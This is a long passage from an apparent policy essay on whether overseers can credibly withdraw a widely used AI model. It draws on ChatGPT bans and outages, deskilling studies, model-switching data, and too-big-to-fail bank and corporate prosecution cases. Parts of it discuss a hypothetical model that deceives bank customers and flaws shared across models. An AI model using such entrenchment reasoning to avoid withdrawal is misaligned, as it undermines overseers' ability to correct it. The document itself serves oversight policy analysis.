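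Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal over sixteen weeks, from eight weeks before Italy's ban on ChatGPT to four weeks after it. They found that output, measured by new projects and submitted code, fell by 6.4%, and that developers' use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. When ChatGPT came back, activities such as reviewing other people's code rose by 9.6%. In their data, the output of less experienced developers depended most on ChatGPT.

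Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too few, because software goes through cycles of design, coding and testing. That is a good reason to prefer their figure as a guide to withdrawal, since people can finish work in hand before they miss a tool, but a longer window also gives the countries more time to diverge for other reasons. Either way, the ban was mild. GitHub Copilot, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard remained available, and guides to getting around the block soon appeared online, although Bonabi and colleagues' checks suggest that this barely affected their results. Developers' loss of about 6% came from the removal of one chatbot, with rivals available, less than half a year after its launch, so it is a poor guide to the effect of losing a 2026 agent that does a day's work unaided.

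Investors seem to have feared something worse. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that shares of Italian companies more exposed to the technology did about 9% worse during the ban than shares of less exposed companies. The gap was larger for small and new companies. But share prices reflect what investors expect over many years, and in April 2023 nobody knew the ban would last only four weeks.

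Outages are shorter and more frequent. Lee reports in *Accounting for AI in the stock market* that Cheng, Lin and Zhao examined eight major ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023 and found that trading on the New York Stock Exchange fell by roughly 6% during them. Another account from the researchers' university, SMU in Singapore, puts the fall at about 10% and compares it with a drop of 3% to 7% on the first full day of a power cut affecting 0.5% of American electricity customers. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) examined private investors' trading in five-minute intervals and found that volume fell by 5.6% and the number of trades by 6.3%.

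These falls in trading volume show how many people were using ChatGPT to trade, but the loss was probably smaller than the missing volume, since a trader can often wait an hour. Cheng thinks the fear that one tool's outage would shut down the market is unwarranted, because the big institutions also have Claude, Gemini and others. An outage measures V(1 − f) over a few hours. It gives almost no information about M or a long T, because customers who expect the service back by evening do not rebuild anything.

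An overseer who looks only at activity can also overestimate what customers would lose in programming. According to *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which used data from more than 100,000 GitHub developers, AI tools raised the number of code changes by a cumulative 180%, the number of projects by 50% and the number of releases by only 30%. If withdrawal simply reversed these gains, developers would make 64% fewer code changes but only 23% fewer releases.

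Some of the cost of withdrawing a model doesn't appear in output figures. For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users in South Korea, mostly students, to keep a diary while going without language models for four working days. They put tasks off, dropped some and accepted lower standards in others. One worked overtime after underestimating how long it took to find materials. They also disliked asking colleagues for help, although two of them found people more helpful than the models. Several felt they understood their work better and that it was more their own. Ten volunteers are too few to show how common any of this is, but the diaries illustrate why people may not use a substitute even when one is nominally available.

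People who depend most on AI may also stay out of such studies. One of the ten participants said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. METR (2026), which measures AI's effect on programmers' productivity, proposed shorter and better-paid experiments because poor compliance had contributed to selection problems in its own research. If the most dependent people refuse to go without AI, studies of the remaining volunteers will underestimate how disruptive withdrawal would be.

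Outages at least give customers practice at doing without a model. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that the network analysts Ookla counted six days of serious disruption across four major AI apps in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them at Claude. A company that has been through several outages has a reason to arrange and test a substitute before it needs one.

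### Whether people could take the work back

If no other model can do the job, f depends on people. The best-known evidence that they lose their skill comes from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths on the doctor's screen. In a 2025 study in Poland, experienced doctors working without AI found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier (2026)* collects the objections to treating this drop as lost skill. The study covered only nineteen doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. The study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, and the number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly, as it should have if the doctors had become less skilled.

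A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed thirteen doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before they had used AI and in 27.2% after losing it. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds ran from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. The Polish figures amount to a 27% fall in the odds, just outside that range, although the two studies counted different growths. But AI had not helped the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps, so they may have had little reason to rely on it. The trial is therefore better evidence about withdrawing a modest aid than about withdrawing a system that replaces most of its users' own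 thinking.

Beginners may be more at risk, because they can fail to acquire a skill at all. *Brainrot (2026)* describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice programmers. Those with access to AI understood the code less well and were worse at finding errors, especially if they used the AI passively. They were not significantly faster. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development (2026)*, participants who asked a simulated assistant for help did worse once it was gone, though this may be because weaker players asked more often. Both experiments were too short to show what happens to someone who spends the first five years of a career with an AI system.

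Losing its former staff matters more to the bank than whether they have forgotten anything. Sánchez reports that in a Swedish trial of breast screening, AI support reduced the work of reading scans by 44%. A clinic that cut its staff to match would need nearly 80% more reading time to go back to reading scans without AI, even if its remaining radiologists were as good as ever. Medical skills take years to teach, so withdrawal would still be slow even if the evidence showed that staff had kept their skills.

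### Dependence across a whole economy

Surveys of AI use reveal little about the cost of withdrawing a model. According to Internet Policy Review, 86% of firms surveyed by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, reported using AI, for purposes that include detecting fraud. A firm trying out a chatbot counts the same as a bank that has dismissed its call-centre staff. It would be more useful to ask firms how many days they could manage without their main model and when they last tested this.

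Governments have also begun to consider the harm of losing access to AI models. In June 2026 an American directive forced Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its Fable 5 model. In August the Financial Times reported that the UK Cabinet Office wanted an urgent assessment of what British consumers and businesses would lose without the most capable models, according to Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone's Problem* (2026). The Cabinet Office gave the task to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade and expected an answer within weeks. Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (2026) reported that a parliamentary committee had already warned that Britain's access could be "cut off at the whim of its partners".

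The IMF has modelled a milder case, in which British firms can still get foreign models but at a higher cost. If the cost of adopting them rose by 25%, the extra output the IMF expects from AI after five years would fall from 3.26% to 0.54%, a loss of about £82 billion a year. A domestic alternative that was 90% as good would recover about half of that. If the cost rose by 40%, firms would give up the foreign models almost entirely, and the alternative would recover about £57 billion.

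The IMF presents these as scenarios. They describe gains that firms would miss because AI had become too expensive. They do not cover the disruption to a firm that has reorganised around a model and suddenly loses it, so they probably understate the losses from a sudden withdrawal. They also leave out rivalry. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) points out that both attackers and defenders of computer networks increasingly need the best models. A defender who loses access while attackers keep theirs is worse off than if nobody had the model.

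### How easily customers change models

All these costs depend on how long a substitute takes to arrive, and customers change models often. Demirer and colleagues studied purchases through OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and found that the most popular model usually kept its place for only a few months. The ten most popular models at the end of 2025 had held 20% of the market four months earlier, and none had existed ten months earlier. The price of matching the best models of 2023 had also fallen about a thousandfold. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that use of a new model levelled off within weeks of its release, and that popular apps used several models at once.

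This is a serious objection to the premise that embedding makes withdrawal expensive. A customer that moves to a new model has in effect withdrawn the old one, at its own expense, because it thought switching was worth the trouble. If thousands of companies do this several times a year, T must be a matter of weeks and M must be small. Developers also routinely retire old versions, and their customers carry on.

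But most of these switches may be between models from the same developer. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Fradkin found that use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped immediately, while use of rival developers' models showed no obvious change. Having access to several models also doesn't make a firm ready to switch. In any month, more than half of the firms in Demirer and colleagues' data used a single model, and most of the others gave more than 90% of their work to one. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as experimentation. A second model that has handled less than a tenth of a firm's work may not be able to handle all of it.

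Models with downloadable weights cost about 90% less than closed models of similar measured ability, yet they never reached 30% of use on OpenRouter. Either the closed models are better in ways the tests miss, or switching is harder than it looks. Fradkin considers it an open puzzle that customers stay loyal when switching seems easy. He also warns that OpenRouter's customers are unusual, since they mostly write software or run role-playing characters. They have also chosen a marketplace built for comparing models, so a hospital or a bank may find switching much harder.

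Customers that switch models voluntarily choose when to do it, and can keep the old model running until the new one works. Those that find switching too expensive don't do it, so they are missing from the evidence on how easy switching is. A withdrawal would force them to switch at the same time as everyone else.

### Four things that might have to go

The strength of the objection depends on whether the overseer has to remove one version of a model, one developer's whole line, every model that shares a flaw, or all AI in that role. The table gives invented figures for the bank, which still loses $2 million for every month without a full substitute.

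| What has to go | Months until a substitute works | Cost of setting it up ($ million) | Bank's total cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| One developer's whole line | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Every model that shares the flaw | 2.5 | 1 | 6 |
| AI in that role altogether | 4 | 2 | 10 |

In the earlier game, keeping the deceptive model cost the bank $3 million. The bank would therefore give up one version or change developers, but it would keep the model if every available model had the same fault or if the only replacement was human workers.

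Removing one version is easy because its successor is usually ready, often costs less and comes from a developer the bank already deals with. But the developer keeps the contract, so the removal hardly punishes it, and a threat to remove one version may be believable and still deter nobody. Removing the version also won't fix the problem if the successor was trained in the same way and deceives people too.

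Switching to another developer's model hurts the developer that loses the contract, so this kind of withdrawal matters most for deterrence. There is less evidence that such switches are easy, since the clearest switching in Fradkin's data was between models from the same developer. A single bank may still need only weeks to switch. Moving all of a large developer's customers at once would take longer, though a shortage of computers may add less to the delay than one might expect. Big cloud companies run models from several developers, and could in principle use the computers freed by a withdrawn model to run rival models. They would need the rival developers' permission, unless those models' weights were free to download.

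If several developers' models share a flaw, having a second supplier doesn't help. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model a group of AI agents that all run on the same underlying model. A larger group would spread the risk if the agents' faults were independent, but when they share a fault, the average loss in the worst cases never falls below a fixed minimum, however many agents there are. Their numbers are only illustrative, but the reasoning applies to any company that buys from three suppliers without checking whether their products run on the same model. A flaw could also pass between developers, because some of them train small models to imitate the output of larger ones. The bank must then wait until somebody repairs the flaw or finds a model without it.

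An overseer may not know at first how many models share a flaw. The bank's auditors have tested only one. If they suspect that others deceive customers in the same way, the cautious course is to remove those too, and the bank has to budget $6 million when $1 million might have been enough.

If no other model is an acceptable substitute, the bank has to use people instead, and it pays their wages every year on top of the initial $10 million. Any competitor that has to follow the same rule also pays these wages, but a competitor abroad that keeps its models does not. The rapid release of new models doesn't help in this case, and the thousandfold fall in prices makes matters worse because it widens the gap between what the model cost and what its human replacements cost.

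### Weights that nobody can recall

Models with downloadable weights make other models easier to withdraw, because customers can switch to them. Demirer and colleagues found that more than twenty companies offered to run some of these models, so the service can continue if one host fails, and customers with their own machines don't need a host. Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #7* reports that a 2026 Economist leader recommended that countries keep "a credible ability to switch to open-weight models" in case they lose access to foreign ones. How well these models substitute depends on the work, and a weaker model may be enough for questions about bank fees. The IMF cites estimates that they come within 2% of the best models on routine tests, but also one that puts DeepSeek, a Chinese model, at about 74% of the best on a broader index.

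The same models are the hardest to withdraw if they are the ones with the flaw, because their developer doesn't control the copies. Other developers will have adapted some copies and released them under new names. A government can forbid companies to use such a model, but each company must then find it in its own products and those of its suppliers.

How long a company takes to replace a model depends on how the company has used it. A company that sends its questions to whichever model is best that month can stop using one within a day, but a company that has trained a downloaded model on its own data and built it into a product has to repeat that work with another model before it can stop using the first.

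## Too-big-to-fail banks

Governments had trouble carrying out threats against widely used institutions long before language models existed. A state that insures bank deposits usually announces that it will let failing banks fail, repaying small savers but leaving shareholders, bondholders and large depositors to take losses. The prospect of those losses should make bankers careful and lead lenders to monitor banks. Closing a bank roughly corresponds to withdrawing a model, although a bank can fail through bad judgement or bad luck without breaking any rule.

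A bank is too big to fail if its collapse would hurt others so much that people expect the state to rescue it. Other banks have money in it, companies rely on its loans, and its customers' payments run through it, so closing it would spread the losses. When the state rescues such a bank, creditors of other large banks come to expect the same treatment. They lend to those banks at lower interest rates and monitor less closely what the banks do with the money, and the banks take more risk. This is an example of moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else will probably bear the loss or waive the penalty.

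Suppose a bank has $100 billion in uninsured debt and a 2% chance of failing each year, in which case its creditors would lose half their money. If they expect no rescue, they will want about 1% a year in extra interest, or $1 billion. If they think a rescue is 80% likely, they will want only $200 million. This saves the bank $800 million a year, and it also makes the bank pay much less for taking risks. Without the prospect of rescue, doubling its chance of failure to 4% would cost the bank another $1 billion a year in interest. With an 80% chance of rescue, it would cost only another $200 million, so a gamble that doubles the chance of failure but brings in an extra $500 million a year becomes worth taking.

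### Continental Illinois

In the early 1980s the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, tried to make its threat believable. According to the Heritage Foundation's *How to Avoid Another Banking Crisis*, FDIC chairman William Isaac warned people with more than $100,000 in a bank, the insurance limit at the time, that they could no longer count on a rescue. When Penn Square Bank in Oklahoma failed in July 1982, large depositors lost money. The FDIC then tested a method of paying large depositors only part of their money right away, based on what it expected to recover from the failed bank's assets. It used the method in 13 failures in 1983 and 1984, most of them in March and April 1984, and hoped to extend it to banks of every size.

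In May 1984 Continental Illinois, the seventh-largest bank in the country, began to collapse. It had grown quickly by lending to companies and had bought $1 billion of loans from Penn Square. According to Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois*, insurance covered only about 15% of what the bank owed, and the bank lost about 30% of its funding in ten days after rumours of bankruptcy. On 17 May the authorities promised to protect every depositor and general creditor, whatever the amount, and arranged $2 billion of new capital. When withdrawals resumed, the FDIC took over $4.5 billion of bad loans and 80% of the bank's parent company. The rescue eventually cost the FDIC about $1.1 billion. It also ended the FDIC's experiment with large depositors, which the agency had been using on smaller banks only weeks earlier.

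The regulators thought that closure would cost far more. The FDIC's *Continental Illinois and "Too Big to Fail"* reports that almost 2,300 other banks had money in Continental. For 66 of them the amount exceeded their entire capital, and for another 113 it was at least half. Congressional staff objected that these figures overstated the danger because they ignored both the insured part of each deposit and what the banks would eventually have recovered. Isaac replied that nobody had predicted that all these banks would fail, but that together they would probably have lost more than $1 billion, and that some would have failed while their money was frozen. According to Federal Reserve History, later studies of other banks' share prices found mixed and generally weak evidence of contagion. Officials therefore based their decision on a hurried estimate of the cost of closure, knowing that they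 would be blamed if it was too low.

Milder sanctions had already failed. After Penn Square's collapse, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, Paul Volcker, and the Comptroller of the Currency, C. T. Conover, whose office supervised Continental, urged its directors to change its managers and its lending. Isaac recalled the directors' answer as "this will be the end of the bank and you will be to blame". The regulators did not insist. Isaac thought that it would have taken "real gumption" to take responsibility for what might happen to one of the biggest banks in the world. A Federal Reserve governor thought that attempts to restrain such banks earlier, when Continental was growing fast and making good profits, would not have been acceptable. The damage was probably done by the time Continental's faults were obvious.

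Continental's shareholders lost nearly everything and its top managers lost their jobs, which is why the R Street Institute describes the rescue as a bailout of the bank's creditors. The FDIC considers "too big to liquidate" a more accurate phrase than "too big to fail". A banker who expects this kind of rescue still has a career to lose, but creditors no longer restrain the bank as they used to.

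In September 1984 Conover told Congress that "we don't have a way right now" to manage the failure of the largest banks. He essentially agreed that regulators could not close any of the eleven biggest and pay off only their insured depositors. Congressman Stewart McKinney replied, "We have a new kind of bank. It is called too big to fail." The Wall Street Journal reported that, for now, the government would not let any of the eleven fail.

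*Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects* (O'Hara and Shaw, 1990) used share prices to study how investors reacted to the policy. It was an event study, comparing how bank shares moved around the announcement with how they would normally have moved. Shares in the banks thought too big to fail rose and shares in other banks fell, by amounts that depended on each bank's size and solvency. Investors were reacting to the policy as the newspaper had described it. Shareholders could expect to gain from the policy even though Continental's had just lost their money, because a shareholder gains every year from a bank's cheaper borrowing and loses only if the bank gets into trouble. The study measures what investors expected the policy to be worth and cannot show whether the banks went on to take more risk.

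### When closing a bank is credible

Mailath and Mester (1994), in *A Positive Analysis of Bank Closure*, asked when a regulator would carry out its threat to close a bank. Shapiro and Skeie (2012), in *Information Management by Bank Regulators*, describe Mailath and Mester's model as having full information and no bailouts. The regulator can see what the bank has done and has no money to give it, so it decides only whether to close the bank or leave it open. The threat can still fail, because the regulator decides after the bank has chosen its investments.

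The threshold for acting is C/H, as it was for a flawed model. If closing a bank would cost the public $4 billion in lost lending and hurried asset sales, and its later failure would cost $10 billion, the regulator will close it only if the chance of failure is at least 40%. A bank that knows this can take any risk below that level without being closed.

A bank's size is only one reason closing it can be costly. In *Too many to fail*, Acharya and Yorulmazer showed that even small banks can expect a rescue if enough of them fail at the same time. A companion paper, *Cash-in-the-market pricing and optimal resolution of bank failures* (2007), works out the mechanism for any number of banks. When one bank fails, the others can buy it and run it well, but when many fail, there are more banks for sale and fewer buyers, with less cash between them. The price falls until investors from outside banking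 buy some of the failed banks, and these investors get less value out of the same business.

In a hypothetical system of ten banks, each bank is worth $10 billion to another bank but only $7 billion to an outsider. Each surviving bank has $2 billion in cash, and the regulator has to pay the failed banks' depositors.

| Banks that fail | Survivors' cash ($ billion) | Price of a failed bank ($ billion) | What happens |
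|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 10 | Survivors buy it |
| 2 | 16 | 8 | Survivors buy both |
| 3 | 14 | 7 | Survivors can afford only two |

Selling the third bank to an outsider would waste $3 billion. If the regulator rescues the bank instead, it has to replace the $7 billion that the sale would have brought in. If every dollar of public money costs the economy an extra 20 cents, this costs $1.4 billion, so the regulator does better to rescue the bank. If all ten banks fail together, no bank is left to buy any of them, and the same calculation leads to ten rescues.

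The banks can anticipate this. A bank that survives when two others fail can buy assets worth $10 billion for $8 billion, which gives it a reason to invest differently from its rivals. But it also has a reason to invest as they do, because a bank that fails along with most of the others has a good chance of being rescued. If a rescue is worth more to the bank's owners than the chance to buy assets cheaply, they will lend to the same industries as everyone else, making it more likely that all the banks fail at once. Acharya and Yorulmazer found that the incentive to invest alike is stronger for small banks than for large ones.

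They also found a less harmful way to deal with the third bank, in which the regulator lends the survivors enough to buy it. This costs the public the same as rescuing it, but the help goes to banks that stayed out of trouble, so each bank has more reason beforehand to avoid copying its rivals. In the terms of the earlier sections, the regulator pays for a substitute and does not rescue the failed bank's owners.

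A study of 33 banking crises between 1977 and 2002, which Acharya and Yorulmazer cite, fits the model. It found that when a single bank failed, authorities usually left the losses to shareholders, managers and sometimes uninsured creditors. In system-wide crises, they hardly ever liquidated banks, and creditors rarely lost anything.

But a regulator can have a good reason to be lenient when many banks are in trouble. Kasa and Spiegel, in *The Role of Relative Performance in Bank Closure Decisions*, point out that a regulator usually cannot tell whether a bank was careless or unlucky. Comparing it with other banks helps, because a recession hurts them all. A rule that closes only banks doing much worse than average therefore punishes carelessness more accurately, and it is automatically more lenient in bad times. Using data on more than 12,000 American banks from 1992 to 1997, Kasa and Spiegel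 found that the condition of other banks in the same state helped predict whether regulators closed a bank. This is what we would expect if regulators followed such a rule, but it is equally consistent with regulators being afraid to close banks when many are in trouble. The rule also works only if banks cannot easily coordinate their risks, and in Acharya and Yorulmazer's model banks do coordinate them.

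*Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) gives a different reason for banks to take the same risks. Funding long-term loans with short-term debt lets banks grow but leaves them short of cash if lenders stop renewing the debt. A central bank can then cut interest rates, which helps every bank that needs to borrow but also finances bad projects throughout the economy and makes the central bank's warnings less believable next time. Much of this harm is the same no matter how many banks the cut saves.

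Suppose that cutting interest rates costs the economy $10 billion plus $1 billion for each bank saved, and that each bank saved prevents $3 billion of damage. With four banks in trouble, a cut would cost $14 billion and prevent $12 billion of damage, so the central bank leaves rates alone. With eight, it would cost $18 billion and prevent $24 billion, so the central bank cuts them. A bank that expects few others to gamble will therefore play safe, because the central bank would not rescue it. If it expects most of them to gamble, playing safe only lowers its profits. Either situation can sustain itself, and a few reckless or ill-informed banks may be enough to shift the industry from one to the other.

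In this model, breaking large banks into small ones doesn't help, because the small ones can still all take the same risk. Similarly, having several AI suppliers offers little protection if their models share a flaw. Farhi and Tirole recommend limiting short-term debt in advance and, if regulation is expensive, starting with the banks that the authorities would find hardest to abandon. Their argument depends on help that the central bank cannot target precisely, but they found that direct payments to troubled banks would not remove the incentive to gamble together, because the authorities could not be sure which banks needed the money.

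### Do banks take more risk when they expect a rescue?

Theory does not settle the matter, because expecting a rescue can also make a banker more careful. Suarez (1994), in *Closure Rules, Market Power and Risk-Taking in a Dynamic Model*, studied banks that lose their licence when they fail. Let v be the value of an open bank to its owners, Π its expected profit this period, Φ its chance of surviving the period and r the interest rate. Then

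v = Π + Φv/(1 + r).

A gamble raises Π and lowers Φ. Suppose it adds $3 million to this year's profit and 10 percentage points to the chance of closure. If the bank's future is worth $50 million today, the gamble costs the owners $5 million in expected future value, so they refuse it. If the future is worth $20 million, the gamble costs them $2 million and they accept. Under perfect competition an open bank has no future profits to lose, so the threat of closure does not restrain it. Suarez also found that a bank could switch abruptly from safe to risky after a series of small changes in competition or regulation.

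A rescue that leaves the owners in place makes them less likely to lose v by gambling, so it encourages risk. But if owners expect cheap funding and public support, v also rises, which gives them more to lose if a rescue is uncertain. Shapiro and Skeie cite work by Cordella and Levy Yeyati on this trade-off between the moral hazard bailouts create and the long-run value they add to a bank. Data are needed to determine which effect is stronger.

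The clearest evidence comes from German savings banks, which lost their public guarantee for reasons unrelated to their own behaviour. A legal dispute led to a decision in 2001 to remove it. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2014) compares their lending before and after with that of German banks that had never had the guarantee. The savings banks cut off their riskiest borrowers. The average borrower's Z-score, a measure of financial health, rose by 7%, the average loan shrank by 17%, and the remaining borrowers paid 0.46 percentage points more in interest although they were safer. The changes were larger at the savings banks that had gained most from the guarantee, and did not appear at the banks that had never had it. Interest rates on the savings banks' bonds also rose relative to those on safer bonds soon after the announcement, which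 suggests that creditors had believed in the guarantee.

This is good evidence that a guarantee affects risk. An unspoken expectation of rescue may not have as large an effect, because the savings banks' creditors had a legal promise, while those of a large commercial bank have to guess whether it will be rescued. Safer lending also had a drawback, because some borrowers who would have repaid lost their credit.

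In *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, Dam and Koetter (2012) studied how a bank's expectation of rescue affects its risk. Comparing banks that expect rescue with banks that don't would be misleading, because weak banks are the most likely to need it. So they used regional political conditions in Germany, which helped to predict whether a bank would get support but, they argued, had no direct effect on its risk. Their data covered the capital support and distressed exits observed among German banks from 1995 to 2006. Raising a bank's expectation of rescue by two standard deviations, a large change, increased its probability of official distress from 6.6% to 9.4%. This estimate would be wrong if politics also affected risk directly, for example if local politicians pressed banks to lend to struggling employers.

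Banks also seem to have paid to become too big to fail. *How Much Did Banks Pay to Become Too-Big-To-Fail and to Become Systemically Important?* (Brewer and Jagtiani, 2013) examined American mergers between 1991 and 2004. Eight of them took the buyer past $100 billion in assets, a size that many people thought would secure a rescue. The buyers paid at least $15 billion more for these eight deals than the prices of other mergers would suggest. Some of the money may have bought other advantages of size, such as a wider network of customers, that the comparison did not fully capture. If even part of it bought protection, banks were spending shareholders' money to make their own closure more damaging to everyone else, which made it harder for the government to refuse them a rescue.

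Other studies have found little or no effect on the protected banks. Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel (2011), in *Competition, Risk-shifting, and Public Bail-out Policies*, used credit ratings to estimate how likely each bank was to receive public support. They found no evidence that guarantees made the protected banks take more risk, except where the state owned them outright. The protected banks' competitors did take more risk, probably because the protected banks' cheap funding reduced the competitors' profits and left them with less to lose, as Suarez's model would predict. The US Government Accountability Office (2014), in *Large Bank Holding Companies*, used many statistical models to compare what large and small banks paid to borrow. Large banks borrowed more cheaply during the financial crisis of 2007–2009, but most of the models suggested that this advantage had since shrunk or reversed.

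The findings conflict less than they seem to. The German savings banks belonged to local governments, so the German result is consistent with the exception for state-owned banks. The funding advantage should also change over time, since a promise of rescue is worth most when failure seems likely. The evidence supports the view that expected rescue affects risk, but the effect depends on who owns the bank, how much its owners would lose anyway, and how firmly creditors believe in the rescue.

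### Whether reform restored the threat

Congress first tried to restore the threat in 1991. A new law required the FDIC to deal with each failed bank in the way that cost its insurance fund least, which often meant losses for uninsured depositors. The Treasury secretary, in consultation with the president, could make an exception for dangers to the whole financial system, but only if two thirds of the FDIC's board and two thirds of the Federal Reserve's board supported it. According to the FDIC, uninsured depositors went unprotected in 19% of failures and rescues from 1986 to 1991, and in 62% from 1992 to 1994. The law clearly changed what happened to ordinary banks. But no very large bank failed in those years, so it remained unclear what regulators would do if another bank like Continental failed.

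Some officials had hoped that uncertainty would limit banks' risk-taking, and the president of the New York Federal Reserve proposed "constructive ambiguity", under which no bank could be sure of a rescue. Shapiro and Skeie give a reason why this might help. A regulator with enough money for a bailout may want to hide the fact, because banks that know about it will take more risk. But a bank's size is harder to hide than a regulator's intentions, and L. William Seidman, who succeeded Isaac at the FDIC, concluded that the markets always knew which banks were too big to fail.

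After the 2008 financial crisis, governments tried to reduce the cost of closing a bank. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created a special procedure for winding up large financial firms and required the largest banks to plan for their failure. If a plan is not credible, regulators can order the bank to sell parts of its business, as the Atlanta Fed's *Notes from the Vault* explains. Many countries also introduced bail-in, which lets a regulator cancel a failing bank's debts or turn them into shares, so creditors pay for the rescue while the bank keeps operating.

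Bail-in does not remove the regulator's reluctance to act. Walther and White (2015), in *Rules versus discretion in bank resolution*, note that a regulator often has private information about a bank's health. Imposing losses on creditors reveals that this information is bad, and other creditors may then run. A regulator with full discretion will therefore be too lenient. Walther and White conclude that regulators should have discretion while public news about a bank is good, but should be bound by fixed rules once the news turns bad.

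Creditors seemed at first to believe the reforms. In *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025) found that, at the same risk of insolvency, the largest American banks paid considerably more to borrow after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008 than before. They inferred that creditors now thought a government rescue much less likely. That inference depends on measuring the risk of insolvency correctly, and borrowing costs may also have risen because investors became more nervous about banks in general. The Financial Stability Board (2021), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, was more guarded in its *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms*. It found that large banks had become more resilient and that authorities had better options for dealing with a failure, but that obstacles remained and governments had continued to support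 failing banks.

The 1991 law's exception was tested in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed. Like Continental, the bank had a concentrated group of depositors, many with more money in the bank than the insurance covered (Marketplace, 2023). Its customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day, and regulators closed it on Friday 10 March. Congress had designed a demanding procedure to make use of the exception rare, but the authorities completed it by Sunday and protected all depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank in New York. Silicon Valley Bank was only about the sixteenth-largest bank in the country. The authorities were worried less about its size than that depositors at similar banks might all run on Monday, so the case is closer to "too many to fail".

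Credit Suisse was a harder test, because regulators had spent years preparing for a bank of its size to fail. Under its resolution plan, the Swiss authorities could have turned tens of billions of francs of its bonds into new capital. Instead, on 19 March 2023, they arranged its sale to its rival UBS for 3 billion francs, with emergency loans from the central bank and a state guarantee against some of the losses. A few days later the finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said that winding up the bank under the plan would have been legally possible but would have done considerable economic damage. Switzerland could have carried out its threat, and had even rehearsed doing so, but it decided the damage would be too great.

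The reforms may still have had some effect despite these rescues. At Silicon Valley Bank, shareholders and some bondholders received no protection, and the senior managers lost their jobs. Credit Suisse's shareholders lost most of their investment, and the regulator wiped out about 16 billion francs of the bank's riskiest bonds. Investors in bonds of that kind had good reason to charge large banks more than before 2008. As in 1984, the threat failed with the creditors who could withdraw their money overnight. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that the regulator had lacked a sufficient legal basis for wiping out the Credit Suisse bonds, and the regulator appealed.

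The sale also left Switzerland with a single global bank, larger than either of the two it had before, and no domestic rival big enough to buy it. In June 2025 the Swiss government proposed requiring UBS to hold enough capital to cover its foreign subsidiaries in full, which would require up to about $26 billion more. The parent could then sell a subsidiary at a loss in a crisis without using up the capital that protects the Swiss business. In November 2025, by contrast, American regulators relaxed a limit on how much the largest banks may borrow relative to their capital. They argued that the limit had discouraged banks from holding and trading safe government bonds.

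## Companies too important to prosecute

Criminal punishment of companies is a closer parallel to sanctions on an AI model than bank failure is, because a bank can fail without breaking any rule. In the United States, a company is liable for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work. The court usually imposes a fine, but a conviction can also lead other authorities to revoke a bank's licence, deny a manufacturer government contracts, or stop a drug company from selling to public health programmes. Shirley (2023), in *Crime and Punishment: Corporate Criminal Prosecution and Corporate Misconduct*, notes that a conviction can cripple such businesses. Employees and customers who had no part in the crime then suffer.

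A threat to prosecute a company is in one way weaker than a threat to withdraw a deceptive model. Withdrawing the model stops the deception, but by the time a company comes to trial, its crime is usually over. Leaving aside justice for the victims, almost all the benefit of a conviction comes from its effect on what other companies expect. In the earlier notation, H is small and B is nearly all R. We should therefore expect prosecutors to back down at a lower cost than an overseer who would also be stopping ongoing harm.

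### Arthur Andersen

At the start of 2002, Arthur Andersen was one of five accounting firms that audited most of the world's large companies. Its staff had destroyed documents about one client, Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts and gone bankrupt. Brickey (2003) recounts in *Andersen's Fall from Grace* that the Justice Department charged the whole firm with one count of obstructing justice after talks about a guilty plea broke down.

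A jury convicted Andersen in June 2002. A convicted firm could not audit public companies, and by August, according to the Cato Institute, Andersen had closed in the United States. The fine was only $500,000, but thousands of employees who had done no work for Enron lost their jobs. In 2005, too late to save the business, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge's instructions had allowed the jury to convict on almost no proof of guilty intent.

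Andersen's clients could at least hire one of the other four firms. Its collapse also had an unplanned benefit. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, found that the extra scrutiny of Andersen's former clients exposed frauds already under way, and estimated from this that only a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. At that rate, even if every company caught is punished, the threat deters a company only if its loss from punishment would be at least three times its gain from fraud. If the company expects prosecutors to back down half the time, the loss must be at least six times the gain.

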